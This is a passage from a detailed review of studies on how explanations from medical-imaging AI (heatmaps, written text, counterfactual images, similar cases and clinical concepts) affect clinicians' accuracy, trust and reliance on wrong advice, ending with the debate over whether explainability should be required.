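The same calculation gives rough estimates for the other experiments. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, predictions alone raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points with the standard model and lowered it by 11.3 with a biased one. The AI would therefore do more harm than good if more than about a fifth of patients received biased predictions. With heatmaps, the limit rises to about a third, but the confidence intervals are wide, so the heatmaps may not have changed it.

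In Yi and Huang's experiment, the boxes did better than the examples by 7.5 points when the advice was correct and worse by 2.5 points when it was wrong. With those differences, boxes would do better overall as long as less than 75% of the advice was wrong. If the true loss on wrong advice were about 11 points, near the upper end of what the data allow, that limit would still be about 40%. Few hospitals would use a tool that was wrong that often, so boxes look like the better choice of the two despite the risk of over-reliance.

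A hospital can use this reasoning only if it knows how often the tool is wrong on its own patients. That error rate can rise quickly when the images come from somewhere else, as it did with the COVID-19 networks. An explanation that was useful where the tool was developed could then become harmful, even if the explanation and the doctors stayed the same.

The calculation also assumes that doctors do not adapt. In practice, they might trust a tool less after seeing it fail, as Gaube's group feared when deciding to leave out wrong advice. Participants in the chest X-ray experiments received no feedback that would have shown them when the tool was wrong.

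### Advice before or after a first answer

One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people form their own opinion before they see the AI's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested ways of delaying or withholding the advice in a task outside medicine. These methods showed potential to reduce over-reliance but also made under-reliance more likely, because participants rejected correct advice or never saw it. Overall performance was no better or worse than when participants saw the advice from the start.

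AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment by Pesapane's group that combined real Grad-CAM heatmaps with AI advice, 30% of which the researchers had deliberately altered. The article suggests that it may be safer for radiologists to read the image unaided and record their impression before they see the AI's answer.

But people tend to defend a first answer once they have recorded it. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The tasks were knee MRI, spine X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy, in which a camera films the digestive tract. The simulated AI was right about 80% of the time in the studies for which the paper reports its accuracy.

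When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer 28% of the time (22–33%). They usually resisted bad advice, abandoning a correct first answer in roughly one case in six when the AI was wrong. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they kept the error about two-thirds of the time. The last two proportions are approximate because the paper's text and table give different pooled values for each.

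The spine X-ray study, with seven specialists and 12 images, was an exception because its participants corrected their mistakes more often than they kept them. It also had the largest gain in accuracy, about 9 points, even though the AI was less accurate than the average participant. The gain across all six studies was 3.5 points (1.9–5.1) in the results section but 2 points in the abstract.

Cabitza and colleagues conclude that under-reliance is the commoner and more serious problem. Their headline figure, an "appropriate reliance" of only 28%, makes it look worse than it is. The measure counts a case as appropriate in these circumstances:

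- The AI was right and the participant switched from a wrong answer to the right one.
- The AI was wrong and the participant gave the right final answer.
- Everyone was right from the start and the participant's confidence rose.
- Everyone was wrong throughout and the participant's confidence fell.

If a doctor is already correct and completely confident, the AI's agreement cannot make her more confident, so the case counts against her. If doctor and AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right from the start in 64% of cases. Most of the score then depends on small shifts in confidence among people who made no mistake. A better measure of under-reliance is how often doctors keep a wrong answer after correct AI advice.

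These results seem to contradict the chest X-ray experiment by Yi and Huang's team, in which physicians given wrong advice made the wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time. The order of work may explain much of the difference. Those physicians looked at the X-ray first but did not have to commit to a diagnosis before the AI's suggestion appeared, already filled in. They could accept it or replace it with their own. Accepting it was less work, whereas to adopt the AI's answer, Cabitza's participants had to change one they had already given. The tasks and readers also differed, so only an experiment that varied the order within one task could settle this.

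### Ten clinicians, ten responses

Averages can also hide large differences between people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers (specialists in ultrasound) and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They would normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but in the study they had to judge by eye, which none of them had trained for.

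They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart, first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and explanations. The explanations came from the model itself, which compares parts of an image with stored examples, as Barnett's model for breast masses does. It showed the matching areas side by side, with heatmaps.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days unaided to 15.7 days with the model's estimate (P = 0.008). It fell to 14.3 days with the explanations, but this further improvement was not statistically significant (P = 0.6), and practice may account for some of it because everyone completed the stages in the same order. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy its estimates.

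That improvement of 1.4 days is an average across ten participants whose results varied widely. With explanations, three reduced their error by 6 or 7 days each, three improved less, and four got worse, two of them by more than 4 days. Changes of a fraction of a day mean little with 65 images, but the range is wide enough to suggest real differences between people.

To measure how far each participant followed the model, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice:

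Weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

The weight measures how far a sonographer moves towards the model's estimate, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she adopts it. If she first estimates 140 days, the model estimates 160 and she changes her estimate to 153, the weight is 13/20, or 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, but the difference was not significant.

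Individual behaviour changed far more than this. Explanations reduced under-reliance in one participant, whose estimates fell within the model's suggested range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them. This person reported that seeing the area the model used had improved their trust and understanding. Explanations caused under-reliance in another participant, whose rate fell from 97% to 69% and who wrote that they "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That participant stopped revealing the model's estimates, and their average error rose by 4.4 days.

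The researchers counted reliance as appropriate when a participant moved towards a model estimate that was better than their own, or did not move towards one that was worse. By this definition, reliance was appropriate for 66% of the images when participants saw no explanations and 69% when they did. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. This is partly to be expected, because the model was much more accurate than the participants and so most of its estimates were worth following.

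Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve (a correlation of −0.74 between the helpfulness rating and the change in error, P = 0.014). With ten participants, one or two people could account for much of this correlation.

None of the characteristics the researchers checked, including age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit from explanations, although ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate link. On this evidence, a hospital could not choose in advance which staff should see explanations. It would have to test each clinician with and without them on cases where the right answer is known, including some that the AI gets wrong.

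## Heatmaps compared with text, similar cases and clinical concepts

A heatmap marks a place on an image, but the doctor has to work out what the network detected there. Other kinds of explanation are meant to help with this, including written justifications, similar past cases, edited images that the network would diagnose differently, and scores for signs that doctors already use.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a heatmap with two of these alternatives in a large randomised experiment using skin photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

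### Four displays for skin photographs

In the first part, 623 lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Each participant had one of four displays, assigned at random:

- the AI's diagnosis and its confidence
- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- three similar photographs of the condition the AI had named
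- a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images.

With the AI, participants' average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
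| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In every row, the loss from wrong advice is about 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain from right advice. The explanations therefore seem to have made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when it was wrong. Text had the strongest effect, and it led to a significantly larger loss than the diagnosis alone when the AI was wrong (P = 0.035).

Text still had the best average, because the AI was usually right. By the formula from the previous section, text would beat the diagnosis alone as long as less than about 42% of the advice was wrong. That calculation weights all errors equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

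The written explanations could not show how the network had reached its diagnosis, because a different model, GPT-4V, wrote them after being given the diagnosis and asked to explain it. In one case, the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the mistake by describing the mole's two halves as mismatched. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. They ran the experiments in 2024, and newer language models might write better explanations or more persuasive ones.

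Lay people were also poor judges of the text. Three dermatologists had rated the quality of every explanation. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants did about 12 points better with text than with a heatmap.

### Physicians and the order of advice

In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI was right about 79% of the time on average. Without it, the physicians' first choice was correct in 11.5% of cases, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by no more than about 2 points with any display, so nearly all of the gain came from correct advice.

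Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because the physicians were right in about one case in nine and their accuracy could not fall much. If a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, her accuracy stays the same even though she followed bad advice. Lay people had only two options and started near 70% accuracy, so following bad advice lowered their accuracy far more.

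A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. This pattern was more common among students than physicians, by 6.7 points (0.4–13.0). But the label also covers people who ignored the AI and got the difficult images wrong on their own.

Physicians improved most with the diagnosis alone (25.8 points) and least with the written explanation (17.7 points). Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.27). One apparent benefit of the written explanation was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

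Half of the participants in each part answered before they saw the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice and explanation first, then reconsidered their answer with both hidden. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group.

Showing the advice first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, but the increase was not significant for any display. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to error. However, the 153 physicians were divided into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points is only three or four people.

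Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This has a drawback, since the doctors in Cabitza's six studies kept most of their initial errors even when the AI was right.

### From skin to scans

The skin experiment is relevant to radiology because in both settings a person looks at an image, a neural network offers a diagnosis, and a second method explains it. Grad-CAM works the same way on photographs and X-rays. The experiment also randomised four displays among hundreds of people, which few radiology studies have done.

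The results may not apply to other kinds of images. A mole usually fills the middle of the photograph, so a heatmap does little to help the viewer find it, but a radiologist may have to find a small nodule among hundreds of CT slices. Most people can see roughly what "irregular border" means on a mole but could not check a similar statement about a lung scan, so they might be even easier to mislead. Radiologists, however, might judge explanations of a scan more critically than primary care physicians, who are not skin specialists, judge explanations of a mole.

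### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested text and heatmaps on chest X-rays. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays. The AI was right 70% of the time.

Here the same network produced both the diagnosis and the text. Its convolutional part turned the X-ray into feature maps, and a text generator trained on real radiology reports used these maps and the predicted finding to write a sentence of evidence. This text was more closely tied to the classifier than GPT-4V's was, but that does not make it a faithful account of how the classifier reached its prediction, because the generator wrote it afterwards.

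The four displays led to no significant difference in overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Yet text was the most popular display and the heatmap the least:

| Display | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 s |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 43.1 s |
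| No explanation | 2.98 | 36.0 s |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 39.6 s |

Participants also guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. Heatmaps may be safer than text, despite being less popular, if they leave readers more sceptical.

Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. Explanations helped when a right AI answer came with a good explanation or a wrong answer came with a poor one. In those cases, text and heatmap together raised accuracy by 4.3 or 6.3 points over no explanation (the paper gives both figures). When a right answer came with a poor explanation or a wrong answer came with a good one, accuracy fell by 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance.

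Kayser and colleagues call the combination the most useful type of explanation. That claim is too strong, because nobody can pick out the matching cases without already knowing whether the AI is right. Across all cases, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. A developer could make the matching cases more common by building a system whose explanations are visibly worse when its answers are wrong.

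### The format of a written answer

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared types of text, without heatmaps. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The other groups received text from the language model GPT-4, as either a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

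| | Short answer | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

GPT-4's accuracy in the table is for its first diagnosis, and the list included the right one somewhere in 80% of cases.

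Radiologists did significantly better with the step-by-step argument than with either of the other formats. But GPT-4's answers were also correct more often in that format, so part of the gain came from better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 89.6% with the short answer, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the argument, and the argument no longer had a significant advantage. They noted that this restriction removes the cases where the argument could have helped most. Radiologists still did better with the argument in a separate analysis of all the cases that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

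The paper attributes the benefit to radiologists spotting errors in GPT-4's reasoning. The last row of the table does not support this, since they followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the argument as with the short answer. The two formats differed most clearly when GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons. Radiologists accepted these diagnoses 94.0% of the time with the argument and 81.2% with the short answer. The higher acceptance raised their accuracy, but it seems to reflect persuasion more than careful checking.

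The list did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so one or two unusual cases could have shifted these percentages.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to change for the network to classify it differently. For a chest X-ray classified as pneumonia, the explanation would be an edited version that the network classifies as healthy. If the only visible change is a clearer patch in the left lung, haze in that patch probably led to the diagnosis. Unlike a heatmap, the edited image shows both where the change is and what kind of change it is.

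Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, made such images with a CycleGAN, the pair of generators that DeGrave and colleagues used to add and remove signs of COVID-19. An ordinary CycleGAN learns how two groups of images differ, which may not be what the classifier relies on. Mertes and colleagues therefore added the classifier to the training. When a generator turns a healthy X-ray into one with pneumonia, it pays a penalty of

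(p_healthy − 0)² + (p_pneumonia − 1)²

where the two values are the classifier's outputs for the new image. If the classifier still gives 0.7 for healthy and 0.3 for pneumonia, the penalty is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. If it gives 0.05 and 0.95, the penalty is only 0.005. The usual CycleGAN penalties still apply, and another discourages changes to an image that already belongs to the target group.

With this addition, the converted images changed the classifier's answer 94.7% of the time, compared with 37.8% for an ordinary CycleGAN. The researchers aimed for complete certainty in the new diagnosis to make the images easier for non-experts to understand. This meant altering the images more than was needed to change the answer. As in the COVID-19 study, a successful conversion does not show which of several changes mattered.

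Mertes and colleagues then tested the images on 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each participant saw 12 X-rays with one kind of explanation (counterfactuals, LIME or LRP). They moved a slider to blend the original into the counterfactual or to fade in the heatmap, and predicted the AI's decision. Counterfactuals did significantly better than both heatmap methods on understanding, satisfaction, trust, emotions and participants' confidence that they could detect pneumonia in future.

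Some of this advantage came from the task. A counterfactual always shows the opposite of the AI's answer, so a participant who saw the lungs become hazier could infer that the AI had called them healthy. The heatmaps did not reveal the answer as directly. The higher trust is not clearly a benefit, because the AI was wrong on half of the X-rays the researchers had chosen.

Ud Din and colleagues rank this study among the most rigorous in their review and cite it as evidence of clinicians' preferences. They count all 118 participants among their 861 clinicians, although they also note that the participants were non-experts. Each participant saw only one method, so none expressed a preference in the usual sense.

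Tests with radiologists have been smaller. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions, each explained once with ordinary attribution maps and once with an animation that turned the X-ray into its counterfactual. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) used a different generator, StyleGAN, and asked radiologists at one university hospital whether the changes were clinically relevant. Newer methods do not always use a GAN. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) builds counterfactual images using a database of the regions that explained positive results in the training images, and compares them with images from GANterfactual and a diffusion model.

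### Similar cases, for and against

To find similar cases, a program compares the list of numbers that a network's inner layers produce for the new image with the lists for stored images. Xu and colleagues measured similarity by the angle between two lists a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Lists of numbers that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. A high score means that the network represents the two images similarly, but a doctor may see no resemblance between them, or may see one that the network did not use.

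The program used in the skin experiment showed only photographs with the same diagnosis as the AI's answer. If the ten closest matches to a mole were six harmless moles and four melanomas, and the AI answered "melanoma", the participant would see three of the melanomas and no harmless moles. A wrong answer therefore always came with examples of that diagnosis, which may help explain why this display increased the harm from wrong advice.

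Cabitza's group has tested two displays meant to avoid this. One, which they call frictional, shows similar cases to make the doctor think instead of just accepting an answer. The other, which they call judicial, presents contrasting explanations, like the two sides in a court case. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with the similar cases. These were the only two studies they reviewed that explicitly tested safety and found a benefit. Another group still needs to confirm the results.

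Networks designed to be interpretable can also show stored cases, as Barnett's model for breast masses does. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine readers of breast ultrasound saw six stored cases, each with a score for its contribution to the result. For one malignant lesion, seven of the nine raised their rating or changed their answer from benign to malignant. But the scores also revealed the network's prediction, so the readers may have responded to that rather than to the cases.

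### Explaining with clinical concepts

Concept-based explanations use terms that doctors already know, such as "dark on the T2 image" for a prostate lesion. The best-known method is TCAV, which the study of planted shortcuts also tested. It works as follows:

1. A researcher collects scans that show the concept and a random set of others.
2. The program runs both sets through the network and finds the direction, v, that best separates their values in one of its layers.
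3. For each scan with a lesion, it calculates how the lesion score would change if the layer's values moved slightly in that direction. This is the gradient of the score multiplied by v.
4. The TCAV score is the share of those scans for which the change is positive.

If a layer has two values, a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8) give (2 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0.8) = 0.4. The result is positive, so more of the concept would raise this patient's score. If the result is positive for 80 of 100 scans, the TCAV score is 0.8. Researchers repeat the calculation with random sets of images to check that the score is not due to chance.

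The result describes the network's behaviour over many patients and may not hold for an individual patient. It also counts only whether each change is positive, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect could score 1. If most of the example scans came from one scanner, the direction could partly represent the scanner.

Ud Din and colleagues describe a prostate MRI study in which seven radiologists assessed TCAV and Grad-CAM and considered TCAV's concept-based explanations more clinically relevant. This fits the lukewarm ratings radiologists gave heatmaps in the other prostate studies. However, relevance is close to plausibility, and an explanation in medical terms will naturally seem more relevant to a doctor than a coloured patch.

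A larger test, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), measured the accuracy of 76 dermatologists on 16 magnified images of moles and melanomas. They first diagnosed the images with only the AI's answer to help them, then again with the answer plus the names and locations of the signs that the network had detected. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

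Some of the gain could come from familiarity with the images, since the explanations came in the second phase. The link between the signs and the diagnosis may also be weak, because Chanda and colleagues added a separate output layer to improve the diagnosis and trained it partly on images where nobody had marked any signs.

### Few direct comparisons

Ud Din and colleagues suggest that similar cases and concepts may improve clinicians' decisions as well as their opinions, though this is less clear for heatmaps. They base this mainly on comparisons between studies. Of the 51 studies, 37 tested heatmaps or other attribution methods, 11 tested examples (including counterfactuals) and six tested concepts. The networks, diseases and readers all differed between studies, so something other than the type of explanation may have caused the different results.

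Experiments that compare several types of explanation on the same task are better evidence, and they give little reason to think that doctors diagnose more accurately with the alternatives to heatmaps. Neither Xu nor Kayser found a significant overall difference between heatmaps and the other displays, and text did more harm than heatmaps when the AI was wrong. Counterfactuals clearly outperformed heatmaps only among lay people, and on measures other than diagnostic accuracy.

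Most studies are also too small to detect the gains that seem realistic. The median study in the review had ten clinicians. If ten readers each assess 50 images with a heatmap and 50 with similar cases, and are right about 80% of the time, the difference in accuracy between the two displays is uncertain by about 5 points either way. A study of that size could not reliably detect the gains of 2 to 3 points found in the studies by Cabitza and Chanda.

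## Reviews of the clinician studies and the dispute over requiring explanations

Ud Din and colleagues published the most complete count so far of studies in which clinicians judged or used explanations of medical images. They searched five databases in November 2025, found 5,687 separate records and kept 51 studies, 23 of them from 2025. The studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians.

The reviewers rated 31 studies (about 60%) as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low. These numbers add up to 52, so at least one is slightly wrong. Any study with fewer than ten clinicians counted as high risk, however well designed, so the 60% partly reflects small sample sizes. A low rating does not guarantee strong evidence about diagnosis. One of the eight was a survey of 97 clinicians' opinions of Grad-CAM explanations, which may be sound but could not show whether the heatmaps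 changed anyone's diagnosis.

Only four studies (8%) took place in or close to live clinical use. One was the emergency-department study of COVID-19, whose result the review misreports. In another, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used explanations of fetal ultrasound scans and found the outlines of anatomy useful in 72.4% of cases. A third study reported more accurate diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries at three centres, but the review does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's answer. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over time, and Ud Din and colleagues note that evidence on patient outcomes is missing.

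### What the favourable counts mean

The review sorts the studies that explicitly measured each outcome by the direction of their results.

| Outcome | Studies | Favourable | Mixed | No effect | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
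| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

About two-thirds of the studies found that explanations improve decisions, but this count gives a study of five readers as much weight as a study of 500 and ignores the size of the effect. Suppose four studies with ten clinicians each find that explanations raise accuracy by 5 points, and one study with 200 clinicians finds that they lower it by 1 point. The count is four to one in favour, but the average effect, weighted by the number of clinicians, is zero.

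The favourable studies also did not all use the same baseline. For decisions, the reviewers accepted comparisons with either AI without explanations or no AI at all. They list the experiment with neurosurgeons as favourable because accuracy rose, although nearly all of the gain came from the AI's answer. Elsewhere in the review, they cite the same experiment as evidence that heatmaps add little.

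Twenty of the studies had no formal comparison. Clinicians only rated the explanations they saw, so a high trust score there cannot show that the explanation raised trust. Even a real rise in trust is good only if the AI is trustworthy. Some of the papers counted share data, such as the 2022 and 2024 reports on prostate MRI.

The safety result is even less certain than the others. It rests on six studies, two of them unfavourable, and the 95% interval around that proportion runs from about 4% to 78%. The two unfavourable studies are also hard to interpret. In one, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases that the researchers had included because the AI was wrong. The review gives no matching figure for the AI without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused this. In the other, the breast ultrasound experiment by Rezaeian's group, the most detailed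 display made clinicians follow the AI less. It may be more telling that 45 of the 51 studies never explicitly tested safety.

### The trials that the review left out

The review's search terms included "surveys" or "questionnaires", so it could easily have missed experiments that measured only accuracy. It does not cite the 2019 retinal study or the chest X-ray experiments by Gaube's group, Jabbour and colleagues, and Yi and Huang's team. The three chest X-ray experiments had 900 participants in total, more than all 51 studies in the review, which had 861, including about 110 lay people.

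A rule against handmade explanations would have excluded two of the four missing experiments anyway, those by Gaube's group and by Yi and Huang's team. The rule does not explain why the other two are missing, because they used heatmaps computed from real models.

Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) apply a similar rule in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. They covered 82 user studies and excluded any in which people had simulated the AI or written the explanations, reasoning that real methods have limitations that a design must take into account. The rule makes sense for someone who wants to know whether Grad-CAM works, but it excludes some of the best evidence on whether explanations make wrong advice more persuasive. Researchers who study over-reliance often write the advice themselves because they need to control when it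 is wrong.

### Cancer imaging

A broader review, *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026), shows that researchers rarely test explanations properly. It mapped 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Post-hoc methods dominated (82.2%), and only 5.7% of the studies used models that were interpretable by design.

By their count, 193 of the 371 studies validated their explanations in some way, and 178, nearly half, did not. More than half of the 193 relied on the judgment of experts or users alone, while only ten relied on quantitative measures alone. The earlier review of radiology studies found a single formal evaluation, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because expert judgment can mean one radiologist looking at a few heatmaps, which tests only whether the explanations are plausible.

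Only 65 of the studies (17.5%) shared their code. Without the code or the trained network, outsiders cannot easily scramble the weights, delete the highlighted pixels or run the model on images from another hospital. They must first rebuild the system, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the COVID-19 classifiers, and their results then apply only to the copy. Forty-five studies (12.1%) reported building their model into a decision support system, and few of those systems reached clinical use.

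### What clinicians ask for

Nearly all doctors say they want explanations when researchers ask them. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 42 of 46 radiologists and trainees said that they could not trust a model without explainability. Yet most also said that a model without it could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as a radiologist. They ranked a model's performance as the most important factor in evaluating its output, followed by its confidence and then the quality of its explanations. 78% considered it crucial to test a model at other sites, and 74% considered it crucial to test it on new patients as they arrive.

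The two answers about trust may be consistent. A radiologist may want an explanation mainly because she has no better evidence that the model works. If so, good evidence of accuracy could satisfy much of the demand for explanations.

The senior radiologists were also unsure whether explanations would help reveal bias in the training data, the use that researchers most often claim for them. Although 86% were worried about this bias, only half thought that an explainable model would be better at revealing it. 86% also wanted explanations to use standard radiological scoring systems, such as BI-RADS for mammograms. Counterfactual images, which Ud Din and colleagues rank among the most promising methods, were the least popular option, chosen by a third of respondents.

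Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 people chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation and with no explanation. They call the participants physicians, although 15% were medical students. Only 12% specialised in radiology. Most participants (88%) agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. The table gives average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, with statements about some of the displays.

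| Display | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Participants found the heatmap less understandable than no explanation, and thought it would slow them down. They liked the box with a written report best, perhaps because it resembles what radiologists already produce. They were rating display formats rather than a working system. Wagner and Schlippe put together at least some of the displays themselves, and one of the combinations did not appear in any published system.

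Half of the AI's diagnoses were deliberately wrong, and Wagner and Schlippe report that 50% of participants trusted the false ones. Even with the display participants liked best, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. These results show that wanting explanations does not protect people from wrong advice. However, Wagner and Schlippe give no results for the same X-rays without AI, so the 50% is an upper limit on the harm from the AI and does not show that the explanations caused any of that harm.

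*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) reports the most specific complaints about heatmaps. Distal myopathy is a group of inherited muscle diseases, and the affected muscles look unusually bright on MRI. The researchers built a network that combined a view of the whole image with a view of small patches. It classified 94.8% of images correctly. Seven radiologists, most of them trainees or clinical researchers, then assessed five of its heatmaps.

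One of the seven called the maps "very broad and generic". Others objected that the colours spread outside the muscles or appeared on one side when the disease affects both. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

The radiologists had good reason to distrust the heatmaps. Blurring the hottest parts of an image first changed the network's score on average by almost the same amount as blurring the coolest parts first, so the maps hardly distinguished what the network used from what it ignored. But the radiologists also distrusted the model itself, which was right about 95% of the time on these images. Doctors can reject a good model because its explanation is poor, as well as accept a bad one because its explanation is convincing. With seven readers and five maps, the study shows that doctors can reject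 a good model for this reason, but not how often they do.

### The argument against relying on explanations

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that explainable AI offers a false hope. They thought current methods were unlikely, for individual patients, to earn doctors' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as many people expected they would.

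They argue from the position of a doctor deciding whether to rely on one output. A heatmap does not show what the model found in the marked area, so she has to interpret it by intuition, and people tend to favour the interpretation that confirms what they already believe. The explanation may also misrepresent how the model reached its output. So an explanation that looks right gives her little assurance that this particular diagnosis is right.

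Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would instead emphasize validation, thoroughly testing the model on patients from the hospital that developed it and from other hospitals. Such tests can show, for example, that a model finds 90% of pneumonias overall but only 70% on portable X-rays. A doctor would then know to be careful with portable X-rays before seeing any heatmap.

They still accept that explanation methods can help developers examine how a model behaves over many cases. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on one of her talks, Ghassemi also thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because its training data did not include patients like theirs. She cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the model's formula than when they could not.

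*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021) also cautions against requiring explainable models. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that doctors may mistake an association for a cause.

A related argument is that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, without knowing how. *“Just” accuracy?* sets out the view of the philosopher Alex London, who wrote that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. On this view, accuracy confirmed by evidence matters most.

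The experiments support much of this argument. Heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased models in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, and in several other studies they added little benefit beyond the AI's answer. The argument is weaker for individual patients, because validation gives an error rate for a group. If a model is right for 95% of patients, a doctor cannot know from validation alone whether her patient is among the other 5%.

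### Replies

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply most directly in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They say that critics present a false choice between thorough evaluation and explanation, because a hospital can demand both. Explanations can also improve the evaluation. If they show that a model relies on something clinically absurd, its developers can discard it before spending years on a trial. Trials are also slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients.

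They also dispute the comparison with drugs, arguing that an AI system is more like an X-ray machine. A patient can take a pill without understanding it, but only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because they have to recognise when it goes wrong.

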